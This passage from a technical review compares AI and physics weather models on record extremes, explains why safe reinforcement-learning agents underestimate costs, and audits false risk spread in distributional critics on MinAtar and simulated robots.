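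*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by comparing HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on records over land in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days. One of its authors is also the lead author of the record study. The reported error rates imply the following numbers for every 100 records that occurred.

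| Model | Heat records missed | False heat alarms | Wind records missed | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 | 99 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 91 | 19 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 90 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 96 | 14 |

HRES generally came first when scored only on records that occurred, as it had for Zhang and colleagues. Under a score that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That second score is also skewed, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

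Biegert and colleagues split the second score into two parts: how well a model tells situations that lead to records from those that do not, and whether its forecasts are too high or too low on average. All the models were similar on the first part, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat behind. Most of the difference between the physics model and the AI models came from how readily each forecasts a record, which a user could change by adjusting the alarm threshold. At the thresholds in the table, HRES gives better heat warnings than Aurora only if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

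Zhang and colleagues, aware of the dilemma, also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still performed better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on two-day heat forecasts, the result depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. The AI models were closer to ERA5, which they had trained on, and HRES was closer to ECMWF's own operational analyses.

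### Forecasting the whole distribution

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, usually about 50, that together represent the range of possible outcomes. It can express a one-in-ten chance of a record, which an average forecast cannot. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, which replaces the 50 forecasts with a bell curve whose mean and width they fitted to past forecasts and outcomes.

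Wessel and colleagues divided the number of heat records that occurred by the number each system had forecast three days ahead. The ratio for WeatherNext 2 was about 0.97, so its probabilities were almost right. The ratio for the physics ensemble was 1.48, so it forecast only about two thirds as many records as occurred. The corrected version had a ratio of 0.72, so it forecast about 39% too many. They suggest that the bell curve's tail is too heavy for record temperatures. In the chatbot forecasts of the previous section, a bell curve's tail was too thin.

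Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the corrected physics ensemble. By this measure the corrected ensemble looks as good as WeatherNext 2, but the measure counts only records that occurred, so it leaves out the corrected ensemble's excess alarms.

These results cover only heat in a single year, and they depend on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues used the analyses, on which both AI models had trained. When they switched to ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead over the physics ensemble and sometimes fell behind it. The AI models were ahead again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50% to 52% of the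 station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

The good results on heat are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather that a global model has in its training data from somewhere else. For example, a temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid. The experiment with strong cyclones from a different ocean showed the same kind of transfer. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models fail beyond their training data and whether they can forecast cyclones more extreme than any in the historical record.

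AI models err in both directions when forecasting heat far beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly maxima. Two days ahead, two AI ensembles forecast such heat 2.2 and 2.5 times as often as it occurred, and two others only 0.64 and 0.68 times as often. The physics ensemble forecast it 8.3 times as often as it occurred, although Wessel and colleagues had found that it forecast too few ordinary records. Different reference data may explain part of this reversal, because Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5, whose climate differs from the physics model's. The ratios are rough because only 28 cases of such heat occurred, many of them probably in the same heatwaves.

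AI ensembles still under-predict cyclone winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three of these ensembles on 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the observed position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast, another AI ensemble, underestimated peak winds in the first part of the forecasts, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles' spread was also too narrow, so the reference winds were often stronger than those of every member.

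The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. Both AI models trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's sharper analyses, yet their winds remained closer to those of ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that the training data is the cause. They tested only cyclones that occurred, so they did not measure how often each model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

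### From forecasts to cost estimates

A cost critic that minimises squared error predicts the average cost, like a weather forecast that gives only the average outcome, so better data would not make the risky action's rare disaster show up in its output. A distributional critic is like an ensemble forecast, which gives a range of outcomes. The results on record heat suggest that its estimates of extreme costs can be nearly right if comparable cases are common in the training data.

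A learned model is more likely to underestimate an extreme than overestimate it when its training data contains no comparable cases. If the worst cost in a ship's log is 20, a critic will probably predict something near 20 for a state that leads to a cost of 100, much as FourCastNet's forecasts of stronger storms stayed near the strongest ones in its training data. Adding records of collisions in another harbour might fix this, since collisions happen in much the same way there, but records of high costs with a different cause, such as delays in port, probably would not. An engineer could miss the error because the critic may be accurate on everything in the log. Sun and colleagues note that giving rare events more weight in training does not help if the log contains none.

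When a learned model extrapolates beyond its data, the tail shape it assumes can make it either underestimate or overestimate extremes. The same physics ensemble forecast too few heat records in its raw form and too many when a normal distribution replaced it. Testing only on recorded accidents would favour a critic that overestimates, so the test data also need to include harmless trials in their true proportion.

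## Why do agents that minimise an estimated cost end up underestimating it?

An agent that prefers actions with low estimated costs tends to pick actions whose costs it has underestimated. This tendency, called minimisation bias, arises even if the estimates are right on average. It therefore adds to the errors that come from having too few disasters in the training data.

Suppose the estimated cost of each action $a$ is its true cost plus noise that averages zero, $\hat Q(a) = Q(a) + \varepsilon_a$, and let $a^*$ be the action that is truly cheapest. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for $a^*$:

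$$\min_a \hat Q(a) \le Q(a^*) + \varepsilon_{a^*}.$$

Averaging both sides over the noise removes the last term and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat Q(a)\right] \le \min_a Q(a).$$

The two sides are equal only if the noise never changes which action has the lowest estimate, for example because one action's cost is far lower than the rest.

If an agent chooses among ten actions with the same true cost, and each estimate has independent, zero-mean, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is too low in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and is on average 1.54 below the true cost. This average bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred.

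Choosing among many actions also makes a cost budget less effective. If all ten actions truly cost 6 and the budget is 5, each has a 16% chance of being estimated below the budget, but there is an 82% chance that at least one will be. If all ten truly cost 4, each has a 16% chance of being estimated above the budget, but the chance that all of them will be is about one in 100 million. In the second case, the agent may wrongly rule out the action with the highest reward, but it will almost always have some action it can take.

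The same bias was first familiar in rewards, where it has the opposite sign. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning, a method that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, to systematic overestimation. An agent that weighs reward against cost has both biases at once. Many such agents use a Lagrangian method, which scores each action by its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost and adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. If ten actions have the same true reward and cost, and both estimates have independent unit noise, the chosen action's cost is too low on average by

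$$1.54 \times \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

The underestimate is 0.15 for λ = 0.1, 1.09 for λ = 1 and 1.53 for λ = 10, so the harder an agent tries to reduce its cost, the more it underestimates that cost. Gao and colleagues likewise expect the bias to be worst while the agent is exceeding its budget, because that is when it minimises cost.

### How a low estimate spreads

Because a critic learns partly from its own predictions, minimisation bias in one state spreads to earlier ones. In the simplest methods, the training target for action $a$ in state $s$ is

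$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose an agent moves through a chain of states, each with ten equally costly actions, and fresh unit noise affects the estimates in every state. Let γ be 0.99.

1. In the last state the estimates are right on average, but the lowest is 1.54 too low.
2. The state before it learns from that lowest estimate. All ten of its estimates are now 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too low on average, including those for actions the agent doesn't choose.
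3. Taking the lowest of these ten subtracts another 1.54, so the estimates one state earlier are 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03 too low.

Ten states before the end, the shortfall is 14.6, and in a very long chain it approaches 1.54γ/(1−γ), or 152. Real critics should underestimate less, because more data reduces the noise and actions usually differ in cost. Gao and colleagues point out that overestimates spread less, because the policy avoids actions with high estimated costs, so those estimates rarely enter a target.

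A robot that chooses a steering angle or a motor force has infinitely many actions and can't compare them all. It usually trains a separate policy network instead, adjusting its actions in the direction in which the critic's estimate falls. Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about rewards to show that this also causes underestimation. Start from the current policy and imagine two small updates of the same size. One follows the slope of the true cost and gives a policy $\pi$. The other follows the slope of the critic's estimate and gives $\hat\pi$, the policy the agent actually gets. Then, on average,

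$$\hat Q(\hat\pi) \le \hat Q(\pi) \le Q(\pi) \le Q(\hat\pi).$$

The first step holds because $\hat\pi$ moved in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest, and the last holds because $\pi$ moved in the direction that lowers the true cost fastest. The middle step assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of $\pi$. An unbiased critic meets this assumption and still underestimates the cost of the policy it produces, but a critic that starts out much too high may not meet it.

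### Why a small error near the budget matters

A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic's values must also be accurate, because the agent compares them with a budget. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this affects a Lagrangian method, which raises λ when the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers it when it is below.

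Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24. The agent is over budget, but λ falls and the policy becomes less careful. If the true cost were 60, the same error would give an estimate of 58, and λ would still correctly rise. In principle the best λ is infinite when the estimate is above the budget and zero when it is below, so a slight error near the budget can switch it from one extreme to the other.

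A lasting error also shifts where training ends up. λ stops changing once the estimated cost equals the budget, so with a budget of 25, a critic that is always 2 too low leaves the agent with a true cost of 27. If the critic is always 2 too high, the agent settles at 23 and probably earns less reward than it could within the budget. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids this by updating λ from the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate. The critic still guides the choice of actions, but λ keeps rising as long as the observed costs exceed the budget.

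### Measurements

Researchers measure the bias by pausing training, running the current policy many times, and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 test episodes for SAC-Lagrangian, which combines a penalty weight with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy, meaning it reuses data from earlier versions of its policy. This reduces the number of trials needed, but the critic must often estimate the cost of actions that the stored data cover poorly, so its estimates are noisier. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within the limit.

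Reusing old data can't be the only cause of underestimation, because it also occurs in on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. Using 1,000 episodes, Gao and colleagues tested two such methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can move the policy and requires the predicted cost to stay within the budget. The PID-Lagrangian method adjusts λ using the current violation, the accumulated violations and how fast the cost is rising. Both methods' critics underestimated the cost throughout training in various environments.

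The main experiments in that paper cover eight simulated tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four of them, a simple robot or a small car must reach a goal without touching hazards, or drive in circles without crossing a boundary. In the other four, a robot runs along a straight path under a speed limit.

Both papers plot the bias over training but don't report a number for it. In their experiments, CPO exceeded the cost limit on the task in which a car drives to a goal, and the PID-Lagrangian method exceeded it with two of the running robots. Wu and colleagues found that their method, without its correction for underestimation, never learned to stay within the limit on two tasks in which a robot has to press the right button.

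In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a similar agent, SAC-Lagrangian, three times on a navigation task with a budget of 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, and the average cost was 48. They measured outcomes but not the critic's predictions, so it is unclear how much of the excess came from underestimation.

Minimisation may not have caused all the bias that Wu and Gao measured, because a critic that has seen few costs will also predict too little. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) measured the bias on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, training each method ten times. Early in training the critics underestimated costs, and agents broke the limit during training and in tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of cost signals and call underestimation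 the "major bottleneck" on such tasks. Later in training, the bias of their own method went to zero, while the methods they compared it with became overcautious or unstable.

Training a critic for a fixed policy would help separate the two causes. Because the policy would not be changing to lower the estimated cost, any remaining underestimation would have to come from the data or the critic.

### An upper bound from several critics

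Wu and colleagues replace the single cost critic with four to six that differ only in their initial weights. The agent uses the average of their estimates plus $k$ times their standard deviation, so disagreement among the critics raises an action's estimated cost.

In the example with ten equally costly actions, averaging four critics with independent errors halves the noise and reduces the bias from 1.54 to 0.77. Adding half a standard deviation ($k$ = 0.5, their usual setting) reduces it to about 0.4. With $k$ = 2, the agent overestimates the chosen action's cost by about 0.4 and a typical action's by 1.6, so it would refuse many actions that are just within the budget. Real critics train on the same data, so they share some errors that neither averaging nor adding standard deviations removes.

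To reduce this caution over time, Wu and colleagues add an augmented Lagrangian, which immediately raises the penalty weight when the estimate exceeds the budget and lowers it when the estimate is below. At their usual setting, the weight changes by 10 per unit of difference, so a weight of 20 becomes 30 if the estimate is one unit over and 10 if it is one unit under. This keeps the policy near the budget instead of letting it swing above and below. The agent then collects more data there, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the safety margin shrinks by itself.

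Adding the critics' disagreement to the cost estimate, to form an upper bound, worked on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit. The estimate started too high and approached the true cost. On a button-pressing task with rare costs, even the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. This is probably because critics that have seen almost no costs agree with each other, so their disagreement adds almost nothing.

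The method gives up some reward. A larger $k$ generally lowers costs, but too large a value keeps the agent from finding good policies. A stronger augmented Lagrangian makes training steadier but slows the rise in reward. The method also needs several critics and, on most tasks, 20 training updates per environment step. Li and colleagues reduced this to one update because the higher number quickly made the policy overcautious when costs were only 0 or 1.

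Wu and colleagues also tested the method on an advertising platform, in four weekly rounds totalling 204.8 million bids. The cost limit was a minimum return for each advertiser. In the last two weeks, their method missed this minimum in 17% to 18% of cases, compared with 20% to 23% for four other methods, and brought in at least twice as much revenue.

### An added cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues correct the estimates only near known dangers. Their method, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. When the agent enters a new state, the method compares it with the ten most similar states in this memory and adds an extra cost that increases with the similarity. The training target becomes

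$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat Q(s',a'),$$

where $c^I$ is the extra cost and β determines its weight.

To keep the extra cost from overshooting, the method compares the critic's estimate with the cost observed along recent trajectories, then raises β if the estimate is too low and lowers it if the estimate is too high. In the experiments, the bias approached zero, and on the running tasks the agents never exceeded the limit during training. Their rewards were similar to or better than those of the comparison methods that also respected the limit.

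A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the two critics remained correlated. Adding a fixed cost everywhere worked even worse. It lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

MICE takes extra computation because it compares every training sample with the whole memory. It also needs examples of unsafe states, either from the agent's own experience or from a log. Harmless states that resemble dangerous ones get the extra cost too, so the method can overestimate the cost of safe actions.

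The correction against overshoot is less reliable for rare disasters. If the recent trajectories contain no disaster, the observed cost is zero, and a correct warning looks like an overestimate. The method then reduces β when it should keep it. The update formula also multiplies β by $\gamma^n$ after the $n$-th update, which removes the extra cost in the long run even if the critic's estimates are still too low. The proof that the estimates converge to the true costs relies on this decay.

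Rare disasters also make the bias hard to measure. In most sets of 100 test episodes, the risky action causes no disaster, so a critic that predicts zero cost would look exactly right.

### From average cost to tail cost

Wu and Gao measured average cost, but the derivation of minimisation bias also covers tail cost, because it only requires noise that averages zero. The plug-in estimate of the risky action's tail cost meets this condition almost exactly. Suppose the agent can choose among ten such actions and has a separate log of 100 trials for each. There is a 99.99% chance that at least one log contains no catastrophe, so the agent will almost always accept an action with a true tail cost of 10 under a budget of 5. With only one action, it does so 61% of the time.

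Less is known about learned tail estimates. On their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues used distributional critics and penalised the average of the worst half of predicted outcomes. These critics also underestimated costs early in training. However, the worst half is a much milder criterion than the worst 5%, and the paper reports bias in a cost value that it defines as an average.

Tetteh and Fleming trained agents on three navigation tasks, using five standard methods that limit the average cost. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The agents trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but a tail cost of 139.

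They then trained agents with a distributional critic that predicted 32 quantiles and penalised the tail cost. On two navigation tasks, stronger penalties reduced the reward almost to zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On two running tasks, a similar critic brought the tail cost within the budget without a collapse in reward.

The navigation failures may have come from underestimated tail costs or, as Tetteh and Fleming suggest, from hazards that lie where the robot has to go. They did not compare the critics' predicted tail costs with the true ones, so their results do not show how much minimisation biases a learned tail estimate.

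## Why do learned return distributions report risks that do not exist?

Researchers who compared learned return distributions with simulated outcomes often found predicted risk that was absent from the simulations. For example, a critic may predict a wide range of returns for an action whose result is certain. This happens because a distributional critic learns mostly from its own predictions for later states. Those predictions vary as the policy changes and as training adds noise, and the learned distribution includes this variation as if it were randomness in the environment.

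### How a critic learns its spread

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced the usual training method. For each action, the critic keeps estimates $q_1, \dots, q_N$ of the quantiles of the cost return. After a step that costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$, it turns its own estimates for the next action $a'$ into $N$ targets, $c + \gamma q_j(s',a')$. Each estimate $q_i$ then moves so as to reduce the average of

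$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]), \qquad u = c + \gamma q_j(s',a') - q_i(s,a),$$

where τ is the quantile's level and $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. For the 0.95-quantile, this is the 19-to-1 penalty from the first section. The only real outcome in this calculation is $c$.

Suppose an action's cost return is always 10. As training changes the policy, the critic's predictions for the next state move back and forth, so the targets range from 8 to 12. If the targets move quickly compared with the critic's learning steps, the 0.95-quantile ends up near 12 and the 0.05-quantile near 8. The critic then predicts a spread of 4 for an outcome that never varies, and it uses these spread-out estimates to train its predictions for earlier states. A neural network adds to the problem because states share its weights, so an update for one state also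 moves the estimates for others.

Even a critic with unlimited data and a fixed policy can get the extremes wrong, because it keeps only a few numbers per action. Suppose a ship waits for a channel to clear. At each step it stays stuck with probability 0.6, at a cost of 1, and otherwise gets through and pays nothing more. The discount factor is 0.99, and the critic has two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75. The target is 0 in 40% of cases, so the lower estimate is 0. In 30% of cases the target is 1 plus the discounted lower estimate, which is 1. In the remaining 30% it is $1 + 0.99q$, where $q$ is the upper estimate itself. The 0.75-quantile of the targets falls in this last group, so training pushes $q$ towards the solution of

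$$q = 1 + 0.99q,$$

which is 100, the cost of staying stuck forever. The true 0.75-quantile is about 2.

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) describes loops of this kind. In its example with two quantiles, one badly overestimated quantile distorts all the others, because they learn from it. Using more quantiles limits the distortion. With 51, only the highest estimate in the ship example rises to 100. The average of the top three, which cover roughly the worst 5% of outcomes, would still be about 37, compared with a true tail cost of about 7. The upward pull on the highest estimate is weak, so training may end long before it reaches 100.

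### Ignorance that looks like risk

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how the learner's ignorance enters the spread. Many different networks fit the same limited data about equally well. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th quantile predicted by a network with weights θ. Clements and colleagues define randomness in the world as the variance across quantiles after averaging over networks, and ignorance as the variance across networks, averaged over quantiles:

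$$\sigma^2_{\text{world}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ignorance}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big].$$

A user with a single network sees only the variance of its quantiles. From these definitions, its average over networks is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(y_i)\big] = \sigma^2_{\text{world}} + \sigma^2_{\text{ignorance}} - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_i[y_i]\big).$$

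The last term is the part of the ignorance that shifts all quantiles together. It is never larger than the ignorance, so on average a single network's spread is at least as wide as the real randomness, and it is wider unless all the quantiles shift by the same amount. If the outcome is certain and each of 51 quantiles has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the network's predicted distribution will typically have a standard deviation of about 2.

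To remove this excess, Clements and colleagues trained two networks and measured the covariance between their quantiles. Errors that are independent between the networks cancel in the covariance, while real randomness remains because it affects both. They tested the method on a small grid where a route along a cliff earns 4.8 on average and a safe route always earns 4. At each step on the cliff's edge, there is a 5% chance that wind knocks the agent off. Over 30 training runs, agents that penalised the raw spread of the quantiles took longer to find the safe route and fell more often than agents that penalised the covariance. Overestimating risk thus led to more accidents, probably because it made the safe route look risky too.

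An audit by Prasad found that the spread of learned return distributions did not get closer to the real randomness as data accumulated. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) states that the spread does settle at the real randomness. One might expect this because ignorance should shrink with more data, as *ADDQ* (2025) explains for a simple learner.

### Comparing predictions with 2,000 real futures

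Prasad trained three kinds of distributional critic on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. QR-DQN learns values for fixed quantiles, C51 learns probabilities for 51 fixed values, and IQN takes any probability level as an input and predicts the quantile there. The audit covered 33 training runs on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. These games give rewards instead of costs, so the bad tail is the lowest returns.

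A spread that is the same for every action does not change a decision. Prasad therefore looked for states where the critic predicts a risk trade-off between its two best actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and measured this trade-off by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |q_i(a_1) - q_i(a_2)| \;-\; |\mu(a_1) - \mu(a_2)|,$$

where μ is the average return. If one action always returns 10 and the other returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, the first term is 10 and the second is 0, so Δ is 10. If the other action always returns 12, both terms are 2 and Δ is 0, because it is simply better. In general, Δ is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

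For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by Δ and audited 49 from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Starting from saved copies of the game at each audited state, Prasad forced each of the two actions 2,000 times and let the agent play on. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the values obtained by resampling these rollouts. Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if Δ between the two actions' rollouts was larger than Δ between two halves of a single action's rollouts, which differ only by chance.

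| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix | Confirmed, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) | 0 of 441 |

Each percentage is the share of trade-offs in the top 2% of a ranking that the audit refuted, with the share for the rest in brackets. The strongest predictions were the least reliable. This is partly because the test can't refute a very small prediction. Selection also contributes, since the highest of many noisy values is usually high because of noise. Minimisation bias arises among cost estimates in the same way.

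The clearest errors were in Breakout states where the player had already missed the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the critic predicted different risks for the two actions, with Δ as high as 0.44. These states made up 20% of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN.

The confirmation test depends only on the rollouts, and it confirmed nothing in 1,617 states, so these games contained almost no real trade-offs large enough to detect (typically about 0.07). This makes some of the other results less informative. The correlation between predicted and measured trade-offs was close to zero for every critic, but there was little real variation to predict. Prasad also shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among the audited states, and the audit refuted 81% of the top ones, compared with 79% before shuffling. Shuffling could hardly matter with so few real trade-offs. The audit shows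 that critics predict trade-offs where none exist, but these games could not show how often critics overlook real ones.

To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average, which pays 0.5 plus or minus an amount $g$ that the agent can see. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs. The other four had $g = 0$, so the gamble carried no risk. The critic's tail estimates were better for the safer action in 99% to 100% of cases. In a version with gambles as small as 0.05, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs at every size.

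In this corridor, the critic ordered the risks correctly but underestimated their size. Such a critic might still choose the less risky of two actions, but it could also accept an action that exceeds a cost budget. The corridor is also an easy case because it is short and the randomness comes directly from the reward of a single step. In the arcade games, the critic has to infer risk through long chains of its own predictions.

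The false trade-offs did not fade with training. In Breakout, 81% of the top predictions were refuted after half a million steps and 83% after three million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The size of the top predictions grew in all 15 QR-DQN runs. The top predictions also differed from run to run, whereas a real property of the game should show up in every run. When Prasad trained four more agents on the same game from different random starts, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of the size of a top prediction.

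Prasad also audited pretrained QR-DQN agents for the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 of the strongest trade-offs, which the agents estimated at 0.184 on average but which measured 0.000. In Seaquest, it refuted only 2 of 14, as most were too small to refute. The agents had trained without the random repetition of actions used in the audit, so these results show that the false spread exists at full scale but are not an exact replication.

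### Following the critic's advice

A false trade-off matters only if it leads to worse choices. Prasad selected top-ranked states where rollouts showed a clear difference between the two actions' true tail returns (the worst 10% of outcomes). Prasad then compared choosing the action with the better predicted tail against choosing the one with the better predicted average.

| QR-DQN | States | Safer action, by predicted tail | Safer action, by predicted average | Loss, by tail | Loss, by average |
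|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The loss is how much worse the chosen action's true tail return was than that of the best choice. Following the tail estimates helped a great deal in Breakout, made little difference in Asterix and did worse than a coin flip in Seaquest. When the tail was defined as the worst 25% of outcomes, the Seaquest figure was 24%. IQN's tail estimates did better than its averages in Breakout (79% against 42%) but worse in Asterix (47% against 73%), and C51's did worse than its averages in all three games. Prasad found nothing in the critics' output that a user could use to determine whether the tail estimates would help in a given game.

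The Breakout result is compatible with the refuted trade-offs, because one action can have a better tail simply by being better at every quantile. A correct average would then also identify the safer action. The critic's averages identified it only 44% of the time in Breakout, so they were poor in these states, and its lower quantiles happened to be a better guide. The result covers only 27 Breakout states, so it is weak evidence that tail estimates are useful in general.

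### Repairs that did not work

Prasad tried three fixes for the critics, each with three training runs per game. One trained QR-DQN to choose actions by the average of its worst 25% of predicted returns, so that it learned from the same tail it would later use. The audit refuted 88% to 98% of the strongest trade-offs and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of five critics lowered the refuted share at the top from 95% for a single critic to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. The five critics trained on the same stored data, so averaging could not remove the errors they shared.

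The remaining repair, recalibration, fits a curve that converts predicted trade-offs into measured ones in some states, then applies it to others. In the corridor, this corrected the size of the predictions while keeping 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. In the arcade games, the only curve that reduced the refutations shrank the top predictions to 12% to 22% of their original size and kept no real trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the critics' spread contains no usable information about the true risk. This may be too strong, because shrinking every prediction towards zero is also the right correction in a game with almost no trade-offs.

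The same architecture could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it directly on them. The false spread therefore probably arises because all three kinds of critic learn from their own changing predictions.

### Two mistakes that gave wrong audits

Earlier versions of the audit made opposite errors. In the first, Prasad copied the simulator together with its random number generator, so every rollout replayed the same future. This made every outcome look certain and all predicted risk look false. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game with random events had become deterministic. In the final version, each copy gets a new random seed.

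The next version used 200 rollouts per action and treated any measured trade-off Δ above 0.05 as real. But Δ can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples push it above zero even when both come from the same distribution. In a Breakout state with highly variable returns, 200 rollouts gave an average Δ of about 0.07 for identical distributions, and 5% of the values exceeded 0.22. As a result, this version confirmed two thirds of the predicted trade-offs, all of which were noise. The excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so the final version compares each state's Δ with the level expected by chance in that state.

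The final audit is still narrow. A single author ran it on small games, and it tests the relative risk of two actions, whereas a cost budget requires the absolute size of a tail cost. None of the games includes a rare disaster like the risky action's, which would occur only about ten times in 2,000 rollouts.

### A check on simulated robots

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, provide independent evidence that the learned spread can be too wide. They trained agents to control four simulated robots, froze each policy and compared the critic's distribution with returns from actual runs. To measure only errors in shape, they shifted both distributions to the same average, then divided the distance between them by the standard deviation of the real returns.

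On this scale, a critic that predicts a single number with no spread scores 1. IQN scored 1.05 on HalfCheetah, 0.73 on Ant, 3.99 on Walker2d and 10.36 on Hopper. A critic can score well above 1 only if its spread is too wide, so on Hopper the spread must have been roughly ten times the real one. The high Hopper score may partly reflect returns that varied little, which would make a modest absolute error look large. Haußmann and Kandemir's critic scored better on all four robots, but still scored 2.25 on Hopper.

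### When the spread collapses

The learned spread can also be too narrow, which hides real tails. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a chain of four states. Only the last state is random, and its reward comes from one of two bell curves, centred on −2 and 2. The distribution predicted in the first state should have almost the same shape as the reward distribution, but IQN learned a much narrower one.

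They give two reasons. A short list of quantiles for the next state is not enough to compute the correct quantiles for the current one, so each update adds a small error. In addition, most implementations replace the quantile loss with a smoother version, the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error when the error is small. A squared loss pulls estimates towards an average. Suppose a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all errors are small enough for the squared part to apply. The τ-quantile should be 0 below the median and 1 above it. Under the squared version, it settles where

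$$\tau(1-q) = (1-\tau)q,$$

which gives $q = \tau$. The two possible outcomes turn into an even spread between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.29. One state earlier, the critic learns from this flattened distribution and the standard deviation falls to 0.19, even without discounting.

Zhang and colleagues counter this by adding a small correction to each target, in its simplest form $\varepsilon(2\tau - 1)$. With ε = 1, it raises the targets for the 0.95-quantile by 0.9 and lowers those for the 0.05-quantile by 0.9, which widens the distribution without changing its average. In the chain, this restored much of the lost spread. But the correction doesn't depend on whether a state is risky, so it creates spread even in states whose future is certain, and the additions accumulate from one state to the next. The method shrinks ε during training, so this false spread should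 fade, along with the protection against collapse.

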